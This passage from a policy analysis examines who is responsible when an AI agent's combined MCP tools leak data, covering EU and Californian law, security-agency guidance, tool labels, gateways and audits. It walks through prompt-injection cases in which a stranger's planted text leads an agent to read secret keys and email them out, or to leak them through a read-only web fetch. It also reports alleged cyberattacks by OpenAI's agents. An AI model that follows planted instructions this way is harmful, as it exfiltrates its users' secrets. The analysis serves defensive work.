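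Article 13 requires manufacturers to assess each product's cybersecurity risks and take the results into account from planning through to maintenance. The assessment must consider foreseeable use and the conditions of use, including the operational environment. A company that advertises its host as a way to connect many servers could reasonably be expected to foresee that customers will combine them. On this reading, the host's maker would have to assess at least the common types of combination. This is an interpretation, but no other provision in the three laws comes closer to a general duty to assess combinations. Article 13 doesn't apply until 11 December 2027.

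The same article more narrowly requires a manufacturer to exercise due diligence when it integrates someone else's component, including open-source software that isn't supplied commercially, so that the component doesn't compromise the product's security. This duty would cover a file reader that comes with the host, but probably not one that the Dublin firm adds later, because the host's maker hasn't integrated that one. Even where the duty applies, a manufacturer that vetted each component separately could approve all three servers. The wording could also be read more strictly, since a component that is harmless on its own can compromise a product that already contains the other two.

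Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other mitigation becoming available. The reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

The leak of the keys would be a borderline case under the definition of a vulnerability. If attackers used it against a real customer, each company could say that its own product had worked as intended, as vendors did in several of the reported cases. But Article 14 also requires manufacturers to report severe incidents that affect a product's security, including those that impair its ability to protect sensitive data. A host's manufacturer might therefore have to report the theft even if it didn't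 consider the cause a defect. Such reports would help regulators find out how often these leaks happen, provided manufacturers learn of them.

The Dublin firm has no comparable duties under the Cyber Resilience Act, because it only uses the products. If it also had a high-risk agent, that law would overlap with the AI Act. The European Parliament and Council clarified in 2026 that a high-risk AI system that meets the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act also satisfies the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. How regulators interpret the manufacturer's risk assessment will therefore matter for high-risk agents too.

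### Liability for defective components and products

The Product Liability Directive lets victims claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to turn it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It treats software as a product. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

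Article 7 lists what a court must consider, including the foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to connect to the product or otherwise use with it. This item closely fits combination risk. A court could find the host defective because it let a stranger's post direct the file reader and the mailbox, even though neither server had a fault. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points to two other items on the list, foreseeable use and the product's ability to learn after its release.

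The manufacturer is liable for the whole product if it is defective. The maker of a component is also liable if a defect in the component made the product defective, but only if the product's manufacturer integrated or connected the component, or consented to someone else doing so. The recitals, which explain the Directive's purpose, state that a manufacturer doesn't consent merely by making a connection technically possible or by recommending a brand, so supporting MCP is not enough to show consent. Listing a server in a reviewed directory and offering it inside the host is closer to consent, but courts will probably have to decide whether it qualifies.

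A component maker also has a defence if the defect comes from the design of the product that contains the component. The search server's developer could argue that the host, not the search tool, allowed a post to trigger an email. This defence is consistent with the argument that whoever has practical control should be responsible.

If several companies are liable, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, and that company can then try to recover a share from the others. Companies can't exclude this liability to the victim by contract, but they can divide the cost among themselves, so promises like the one in Anthropic's developer terms may still hold between the parties. The Directive allows a manufacturer to waive its claim against a small firm that supplied a software component, but the manufacturer doesn't have to.

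Volunteers who develop open-source software outside any commercial activity aren't liable under the Directive. If a company builds a volunteer-made server, such as a file reader, into its product, the company is liable for defects in that server. If the user adds the server instead, no one may be liable for its defects, although the host's maker could still be liable for defects in the host.

The Directive has the rule that best fits combined products. Its main weakness is that the losses it covers don't include the most typical harm those products cause, which is data theft. Only natural persons can claim, so the Dublin firm can't. They can recover for death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that they don't use professionally. An attacker who steals keys only copies them, so that loss isn't covered. A home user could have a claim if their agent deleted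 the family photos on a stranger's instructions, but would have none under this law for the loss of privacy alone if the agent mailed the photos to the stranger.

Data protection law covers more of that harm. If the leaked files contained clients' personal data, the clients could seek compensation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) from the Dublin firm, which decides how and why to use the data. The GDPR also requires the firm to take security measures that suit the risk. Before starting any processing likely to put people at high risk, the firm must assess the planned processing as a whole. An honest assessment of an agent that can read client files, read strangers' messages and send email would have to consider those three abilities together. Some deployers therefore have a duty to assess combined tools, but only when personal data is involved, and the GDPR doesn't oblige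 the host's maker to supply the tool list in a useful form. The GDPR also exempts home users who handle data for purely personal purposes.

Contracts and national negligence law govern other losses. The Commission proposed a directive to make it easier to sue over careless use of AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Why legal scholars find the division incomplete

Several papers from 2026 support the AI Act's basic approach of dividing duties among the companies in the value chain, from the model's developer to the deployer. Gardhouse and colleagues note that some risks are easier to handle in the model than in every product built on it. They also think the amended duty to cooperate addresses part of the problem, because a company that becomes a provider can get information from the original provider.

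They still find that the approach fits agents poorly. The Act is written for systems with clear boundaries when they go into use and fairly stable risks, but a user can add a server to an agent at any time. A model's developer can't foresee every risk from a particular set of tools, while the deployer knows the tools but has less expertise. The scholars conclude that disclosure duties don't solve the problem of divided responsibility. This seems right for the leak of the keys, which no disclosure about a single server would have revealed.

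The makers of the most capable models have further duties under the AI Act and can follow a voluntary code of practice to meet them. Signatories must evaluate a model in realistic conditions, including as part of an agent with tools. A developer could use such a test to measure how often its model follows planted instructions when it has access to files and email. But the code requires every signatory to examine only four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must consider other risks only if they could significantly affect the EU market and spread widely. The theft of one firm's keys would not qualify, though a weakness that exposed every user of a popular model might.

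*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides the chain into model providers, companies that fine-tune models, integrators and deployers. An independent developer of an MCP server doesn't fit easily into any of these groups. The developer may never have dealt with the company that makes the host, and may not know the deployer exists.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to describing combination risk. It gives three reasons why a business may not know about a risk in its AI system: suppliers may keep what they know confidential, a supplier may not realise that it has created a risk, or the risk may arise only when the suppliers' technologies interact. More disclosure would help with the first problem but not much with the last, because no supplier has the relevant information to disclose.

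Reed and colleagues propose allocating responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. The regulated business that uses the system would keep the main responsibility. They are writing about businesses such as banks and online platforms, which already have compliance staff, so this part of the proposal is a poor fit for a small firm or a home user. The four criteria can also conflict. The search server contributed the attacker's text, but its developer had no control over the mailbox, so responsibility is easier to assign here by knowledge and control than by contribution. Microsoft, which makes hosts, helped fund the research, although the proposal would extend regulation to suppliers like it.

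### What the security agencies recommend

Official guidance addresses the risks of combining components more directly than the laws do, but nobody has to follow it. Cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly wrote the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026). The agencies write that security risks in agents often come from interactions between components, and that traditional analysis of single components is "insufficient".

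Their alternative is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that engineers developed for studying accidents in complex systems. Applied to the leak of the keys, it would run roughly as follows:

1. The analyst names the loss to prevent, here that secret keys reach an outsider.
2. The analyst draws the control structure, which shows who can direct whom. The user directs the agent, the agent directs the three servers, and their results come back to the agent.
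3. For every action, the analyst asks when it would be unsafe. Sending an email is unsafe if the agent has read secret data and a stranger's text has influenced the message or the recipient.
4. The analyst works out how this could happen and what would prevent it, such as an approval step before the email or a limit on the folders the agent can read.

The third step is to examine an action in its context, which reveals the danger that separate reviews of the servers miss. This takes an expert's time, so it suits only larger firms. The agencies place the method in a chapter on future risks, addressed to security practitioners and researchers, so it is weaker advice than their recommendations for everyday use.

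The everyday recommendations on third-party components mostly concern one component at a time. The agencies recommend that organisations check that components come from trusted sources, keep a register of them, and restrict agents to an approved list of tools and versions. All three servers in the example could pass these checks. Other recommendations would have helped more:

- People should approve actions for which an error would be costly, and the agencies give sending data out of the network as an example. A person could have stopped the email.
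- Agents should have separate roles, such as reading and acting. An agent that reads strangers' posts would then have no mailbox. It could still pass the planted text to the agent that has one, so the agencies also recommend strict controls on what agents hand to each other.
- Organisations should include a component only if its owner fully understands and accepts the risks, including outside effects and processes that it might trigger. For a mail server, that should include what the agent's other tools could feed into it.

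The agencies also recommend retesting agents under different conditions, including changes in their tools. But they acknowledge that gaps in existing tests make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. An organisation could therefore follow the advice carefully and still not know whether its combination of tools is safe.

The agencies want organisations to define in their policies who is legally accountable for an agent and who owns its risk. They also recommend that designers or operators, not the agent, decide when a person has to approve an action. Accountability can be hard to establish after an error. In the agencies' scenario of an erroneous payment, several agents each make part of the decision, the logs are scattered, and nobody can identify which component or design choice caused the error. Naming an owner beforehand at least settles who has to investigate.

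The guidance is less clear about who should examine a set of tools. Its advice on third-party components is in a chapter for developers and vendors, which notes that operators may want to consult it. With MCP, operators often add the components after the vendor has finished its work. The chapter on deployment addresses operators and recommends threat modelling, in which an organisation works out how somebody could attack its system. A joint check of the connected servers would fit within threat modelling, though the agencies don't describe one.

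Their simplest advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to grant them broad access. Following this advice would prevent most serious leaks, but it would also rule out the accountancy practice's agent, which answers clients' email from their files. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) extended these limits to individuals and recommended that a person review and approve an agent's actions. Like the warnings in hosts, this safeguard depends on people reading what they approve. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in advice that New Business republished, adds that organisations should plan for incidents in which somebody misuses an agent or loses control of it.

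Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for agents in January 2026. It recommends that organisations assess risks before deployment, limit an agent's tools and data, and make people meaningfully accountable, including by requiring their approval at important steps. Like the Five Eyes agencies' guidance, it places responsibility mainly on the organisation that deploys the agent, but it also gives some to end users.

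None of these laws and guidance documents expressly requires anyone to assess the combination of tools used in a session. The Cyber Resilience Act's risk assessment and the Product Liability Directive's test for defects can both be read to cover combinations, with responsibility falling mainly on the host's maker. The guidance places responsibility mainly on the organisations that build and deploy agents. A short official explanation of how Article 13 of the Cyber Resilience Act applies to hosts that accept outside servers could remove much of the uncertainty without a new law.

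### What the courts have been asked to decide

Courts have so far dealt with simpler divisions of responsibility. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 Canadian case in which a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. That same year, a federal court in California allowed a claim to proceed that Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, had acted as an agent of the employers that used it. The first case suggests that a deployer can't shift responsibility to its software, and the second suggests that the supplier may also be liable. Neither case involved tools from several independent makers.

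Blycha and colleagues also argue that deployers can no longer call harm from agents unforeseeable. In negligence law, harm usually counts as foreseeable if someone could foresee that kind of harm, even if they couldn't predict exactly how it would happen. Published incidents have made the kind of harm agents can cause well known. The argument applies at least as strongly to a host's maker that has received a report about a dangerous combination. Cursor told Zenity that the Jira attack was a known issue, and a future claimant may be able to use that statement as evidence. Knowledge alone doesn't establish negligence, though, because the claimant would also have to show that a reasonable company would have done more.

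The most prominent new case is *People of the State of California v OpenAI Foundation*. According to Blycha and colleagues, California filed it on 16 November 2026, after several alleged cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents and models, including the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that it misled the public about safety. Blycha and colleagues report no court ruling on these claims.

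The case could help define what care a court expects from a company that runs powerful agents. It is less likely to settle how to divide responsibility for the leak of the keys, because OpenAI built the models and ran the tests itself. The court won't have to choose among a host's maker, three server developers and a customer who connected the servers.

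## Which institutions could check combinations at scale

A court can only divide the cost of a leak after it has happened. Preventing leaks requires someone to check combinations of tools routinely, for millions of users, at a price someone will pay. Four arrangements could do some of this checking, and parts of each already exist.

| Arrangement | Who does the work | Who pays | What it sees |
|---|---|---|---|
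| Shared labels in the protocol | Server developers write them and hosts read them | Developers and host makers | What each tool claims to do, and the full set once a host adds it up |
| Registry or scanner service that grades servers | The service's staff and software | Its backers or customers | Individual servers, and a user's set only if somebody supplies it |
| Gateway | The deployer's security team | The deployer | Calls and results that pass through it |
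| Independent auditor | Outside specialists | Usually the company under audit | Whatever the company gives it access to |

It is harder to establish how each arrangement copes with tools that change, and whether it prevents any leaks.

### Labels that developers write themselves

Since its March 2025 version, MCP has let developers attach four yes-or-no hints, called tool annotations, to a tool. If the developer leaves them out, hosts should assume the riskier answer for each.

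| Hint | What "yes" means | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | No |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, not only add to it | Yes |
| `idempotentHint` | The host can safely repeat the same call | No |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside people or systems | Yes |

The host can use these hints to decide whether to skip the approval prompt for a read-only tool, warn the user before a destructive call, retry a call that is safe to repeat, or treat the output of an open-world tool as untrusted.

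The hints are a poor match for the lethal trifecta. The next table gives plausible hints for the five tools used earlier to illustrate the capability labels (P for private data, U for untrusted content, O for an outlet). It assumes that the currency converter gets its rates from an outside service.

| Tool | Read-only | Open-world | Capability labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| `search_posts` | Yes | Yes | U |
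| `read_mailbox` | Yes | Yes | P, U |
| `convert_currency` | Yes | Yes | none |
| `read_file` | Yes | No | P |
| `send_email` | No | Yes | O |

The first three tools have the same hints, although their capability labels all differ. No hint identifies private data, and `openWorldHint` doesn't distinguish receiving text from sending it. The read-only hint could make a leak easier. A tool that fetches web pages changes nothing, so its developer can correctly mark it as read-only, but planted text can make the model put stolen data in the address it requests. A host that skips approval for read-only tools would send the data out without asking.

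The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) reviewed the hints in March 2026, called risk "a property of the session" and listed five open proposals for new labels. GitHub and OpenAI wrote the most relevant proposal, on trust and sensitivity, after finding gaps while running MCP in production. Another would add a broad set of labels for governance and user interfaces. The other three would each add a single hint, about unsafe output, secrets or trust.

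More labels won't stop dishonest developers from mislabeling their tools. MCP's maintainers write that "An untrusted server can lie", for example by marking a tool as read-only when it deletes files. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, raised this problem during the original review when he asked how a host could use a flag it couldn't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, argued that hosts should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers. As a compromise, the specification lets each host decide how much weight to give them.

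Ignoring all labels from untrusted servers seems too strict for combination risk. A developer has little reason to claim falsely that a tool can send data out, because that would only bring more warnings. A host could therefore accept unfavourable labels from any server and favourable ones only from servers it trusts. That would be enough to flag the three servers in the key leak if their developers had labelled them honestly.

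It wouldn't help with missing labels. If a host assumed that every unlabelled tool had all three parts of the trifecta, a single unlabelled tool would trigger the alarm. In the sample of 1,856 tools mentioned earlier, 82% had no annotations, so most sessions of any size would trigger it.

Host makers have also done little with the labels that exist. According to the maintainers, no MCP client lets users filter tools by annotation or shows annotations in its approval prompts. The closest equivalent in use is the read-only mode of GitHub's server. It should have prevented the attack on that server described earlier, in which the agent leaked private projects by posting to a public one. About 17% of users enable the mode, so some users will accept a less capable agent, but this figure covers one product and doesn't measure how many leaks the mode prevented. Many of the other users presumably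 leave it off because they want the agent to write something.

The maintainers say adoption is uneven partly because MCP's users want different things. Developers of autonomous agents find confirmation prompts a nuisance and rely on isolated environments instead, while large companies want more labels than the protocol offers.

An interest group led by employees of GitHub and OpenAI is working on this. Under its April 2026 charter, published by the Model Context Protocol project, the group can only make recommendations, and changes to the specification must go through the usual proposal process. As of May, all four proposals on its agenda were still drafts, and the group hadn't set a meeting schedule.

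Two of the group's open questions are whether a tool's labels should be able to vary between calls and whether its responses should carry their own labels. With response labels, a mailbox tool could mark a message from an outside sender as untrusted and leave a colleague's unmarked, so the host would raise fewer alarms. One of the drafts proposes preflight checks, which could let a host find out more about a call before making it. For example, a mail tool might report that a message is going only to the user's own address. With either response labels or preflight checks, the host would still depend on the server to provide accurate information.

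### Registries and services that grade servers

A registry or scanner firm could instead write the labels once for all users, so hosts wouldn't have to trust each developer. Manually checking the whole official registry at the rate of the census of public servers would cost roughly $200,000 to $600,000, depending on how one reads the census's hours.

For combinations, a registry would do better to publish what each tool contributes to the risk than to give each server a letter grade. Grades would be misleading because the search tool, the file reader and the mail tool could all deserve an A, and averaging them would give the set an A too. If the registry listed each tool's contribution, a host could tell the user "this server adds a way to send data out, and you already have the other two ingredients".

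To grade a user's whole set of tools, a service needs a list of them. The host could send that list, but this would reveal which bank, clinic or employer's systems the user has connected. The host could instead download the labels and do the comparison itself. If the 21,643 servers in the official registry average nine tools each, as in the census, there are about 195,000 tools. A table with a 32-byte fingerprint and a set of labels for each tool would take up less than 7 megabytes, which a laptop could easily store.

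A fingerprint here is a short code calculated from a tool's name, description and inputs. If the developer changes any of these, the code no longer matches, and the host can detect that the label is out of date. This would work well for honest updates, but it wouldn't detect a change in what a remote server's tool does if the operator kept the same description. The registry couldn't detect that either without running the tool again.

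Grading sets directly makes more sense when many people use the same set, such as a plugin that comes with several connectors. A registry could test each of these sets against planted text and repeat the test whenever any part of the set changed. Snyk probably knows more than any registry about which sets are widely used, because of the information it gets through Agent Scan. If its customers agreed, it could publish anonymous counts of the most common combinations.

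Who pays could affect the quality of the grades. A service that charges developers for a grade has a reason to be lenient, since a developer who gets a bad one may go elsewhere. Host makers would be better customers, because a missing label puts their own users at risk. But they too might prefer a service that interrupts people less often.

There is little evidence that grading would work for combinations. The scanners that would do much of the labelling had mixed results even on single servers, and nobody has published a test of grades for sets of servers. People don't choose servers by grade today, so it is also unclear whether grades would change their choices.

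### Gateways that watch the session

Labels can inform a decision, but MCP's maintainers don't consider them a means of enforcement. They advise anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool can't leak data to use network controls or an isolated environment. A gateway can provide some of that control, because calls to the servers pass through it and it can block them.

It can also wait until a session becomes dangerous before it intervenes. In the leak of the keys, a gateway with good labels could work like this:

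1. The search tool returns posts from strangers, and the gateway marks the session as having read untrusted content.
2. The file reader returns the configuration file, and the gateway marks the session as having read private data.
3. The model calls the mail tool. The gateway finds both marks and holds the message until a person approves it.

A gateway could let a user send email without interruption if the user had only read local files that day. A host that counts capability labels would issue a warning even then, so the gateway should produce fewer warnings.

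But the rule needs suitable labels. The maintainers give the example of a policy that blocks open-world tools in any session that has accessed private data. With today's hints, that policy would block the currency converter as well as the email.

A gateway also can't monitor tools built into the host unless the host reports them, because it sits between the host and its servers. In the Jira attack, Cursor read the secrets and sent them out with its own tools, so a gateway would have detected only a developer opening a ticket. A company could address this by switching off the built-in tools or by also controlling the laptop's network access.

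Grouping related calls is also difficult because MCP no longer has its own sessions. A gateway that groups all of an employee's calls for the day could block an afternoon email because of a morning web search, but if it groups too few calls, it could miss a leak that takes an hour. Most simply, the host could attach a session number to every call, but the deployer would then depend on the host maker to add one.

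Gateways handle changing tools better than a yearly review because they can hold back any tool whose definition has changed, but someone then has to review the change. If a company uses 50 servers and each changes once a month, its security team has more than two changes to review every working day.

Deployers pay for gateways themselves, so gateways are mostly limited to organisations with technical staff. A small firm could rent a gateway from a provider, but the provider would then see the contents of the firm's files and mail and might hold its login tokens. One break-in at the provider could therefore expose many customers.

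The evidence for gateways is also thin. GitHub's setup for automated workflows shows that a company can run agents behind one, but not how many leaks this prevents. A useful trial would run the same attacks and the same ordinary office tasks with and without a gateway, and count the leaks and interruptions.

### Independent auditors and California's two laws

An outside auditor could run that trial for a host or a gateway. On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws regulating who may call themselves an AI auditor. California is the first US state to do so, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

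California's AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in the state without registering and paying an annual fee, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work and must keep their reports for at least ten years. Each report must describe the audit's limitations. For an agent, these could usefully include the servers and built-in tools the auditor didn't test.

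SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier. The state's Government Operations Agency will designate some auditors as independent verification organisations if they show expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing how to measure them. The law's final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gave the agency until January 2028 to publish the criteria. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed nine days after the laws, moved that deadline to 1 May 2027 and brought the first steps on the register forward to 1 December 2027.

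Neither law requires a company to have an audit, despite the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. SB 813 offers a legal incentive instead. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed one of the standards identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq calls the phrase unclear but says courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An audit could also count against a company that, for instance, ignored the auditor's warning about a dangerous set of tools. Since nobody has publicly shown a loss from combined tools, host makers may not value this protection much yet.

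SB 813's definition of AI is broad enough to include a host connected to several servers, although the bill doesn't mention agents, tools or combinations. The definition covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs that can affect physical or virtual environments, so a verification organisation could examine such a set-up. But a covered audit concerns compliance with state law, and neither of the two laws requires anyone to assess tools together. A scanner firm that warns customers about toxic flows probably doesn't need to register unless it sells the result as proof of compliance.

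The agency could still make combinations part of the work. It has to consider how well an applicant assesses the risks of an AI system "in operation", and an agent in operation normally has several tools. It could ask applicants who want to audit agents how they test servers together. The law requires the agency to set up working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so people who build hosts could help write that question.

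An earlier version of the bill went further towards common tests. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, a new commission would have published minimum standards for legal compliance and advanced standards for safety. The final law creates no such commission, and each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods. Two verification organisations could therefore test the same host against different sets of servers and reach opposite conclusions.

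The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because they would create a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The objection has some force for tool combinations, since even MCP's own labels for private and untrusted data are drafts. However, the law requires the agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards as far as practicable. OpenAI, which makes hosts as well as models, supported both bills.

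### What an auditor could realistically test

An auditor can't follow every user's session, and an approval of a particular set of servers soon goes out of date. Suppose a session has ten servers and each has a 5% chance of changing its tools in a given month. The chance that none has changed is 60% after one month and about 0.2% after a year. These rates are invented, but if the real ones are anywhere close, an annual audit of a fixed set would have little value.

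Auditing the host's method of checking would be more useful. The auditor could connect the host to sets of servers known to be dangerous or safe, plant text in some, and record when the host warns the user, blocks a call or leaks data. The results would remain useful after a server changed, as long as the host's method stayed the same. The audit would also give makers of scanners and gateways the test of combinations they need and currently lack.

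Showing that leaks are rare takes many attempts. Even if GPT-5's 75 attempts without a leak had been independent, a true leak rate of almost 4% would still produce that result one time in twenty. To rule out a rate above 0.1% with the same confidence, an auditor would need about 3,000 attempts without a leak. The auditor would also have to keep the planted texts secret and replace them regularly, because host makers could otherwise train their models to refuse those wordings.

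The company under audit will usually pay for the audit. SB 813 allows a verification organisation to charge market rates but forbids any payment that depends on the result. That rule removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an auditor may still want the company to hire it again. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the AI companies (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*).

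In November, the experts Newsom had convened proposed that California license verification organisations and consider having officials assign audits to them, so that companies no longer choose their own auditor. The organisations would also test continuously and give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Continuous testing would suit agents much better than an annual report. The proposals are not binding unless the legislature adopts them.

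It is also unclear which companies the proposals would cover. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes baseline standards for "all AI companies", whereas UA.News refers to the major developers of advanced models. If the proposals cover only those developers, a company that makes a host but relies on other companies' models might not have the duty. The proposals mainly address catastrophic harm and loss of control, so even a covered company might not have to test whether an email tool can leak a customer's keys.

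With the criteria for verification organisations not due until May 2027, there is no record yet of how well the Californian system works.

### How pharmacists check combinations of drugs

Medicine has dealt with a similar problem for decades. Two drugs can each be safe and still harm a patient who takes both, and there are too many drugs to test every combination on people. Drug makers, database publishers and pharmacists divide the work of checking for harmful interactions.

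A drug's maker tests selected pairs of drugs. The International Council for Harmonisation, where regulators and the industry agree on common rules, describes the method in its 2024 M12 guideline. The maker first studies in the laboratory which enzymes break the drug down and which ones it blocks or stimulates. If the results suggest a problem, volunteers may take the drug with an "index" drug, whose relation to a particular enzyme is well understood. Midazolam, a sedative, is an index drug for CYP3A, an enzyme that breaks down many medicines. If the new drug sharply raises the level of midazolam in the blood, it will probably also raise the levels of other drugs that depend on CYP3A.

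Knowing which enzymes a drug affects is a little like having capability labels for a tool, and a registry could adapt the idea of index drugs to test new servers with little machine time. It could keep a standard web reader, file reader and mail tool. Each new server would replace a different standard tool in up to three test sets, and the registry would run attacks on each set. With ten runs per set and two minutes per run, this would take up to an hour of machine time per server. A hundred machines could cover the official registry in about nine days.

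Publishers then collect the results in databases that pharmacies and hospitals use in their software. Scheife and colleagues noted in their 2015 recommendations that publishers and health organisations use different methods to evaluate the evidence on interactions. Competing registries would probably disagree about labels in the same way unless they shared definitions.

A pharmacist compares a new prescription with the patient's other drugs. In the United States, the Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act of 1990 required states to provide for this review before pharmacists fill prescriptions under Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. The host is in the most similar position for tools because it has the actual list of tools. Unlike the host, a pharmacist is a trained professional who can phone the doctor. But a pharmacist may not know about a supplement the patient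 bought elsewhere, while the host's list at least includes its own built-in tools.

Even the mature software that pharmacies use to check for drug interactions makes many mistakes. In 2011, Saverno and colleagues reported testing it in 64 Arizona pharmacies with prescriptions for a fictitious patient. Only 28% of the pharmacies had software that correctly identified which drugs interacted and which didn't. Warnings also lose their effect when there are too many. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Host makers should expect untrained users to override warnings at least as often.

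The comparison with drug interactions fails in several ways. The operator of a remote server can change a tool between two calls, while a drug maker can't change the formula of an approved pill overnight. Regulators also require evidence before a new drug goes on sale, but anyone can publish a server. The rate at which a drug interaction harms patients will probably stay about the same from one year to the next. Agents, however, can follow instructions from strangers, and an attacker who learns which wording a host blocks can try another. A pharmacist can therefore check a combination when dispensing it, but a host would need to check again whenever the tool list changes and once more before it sends anything out.
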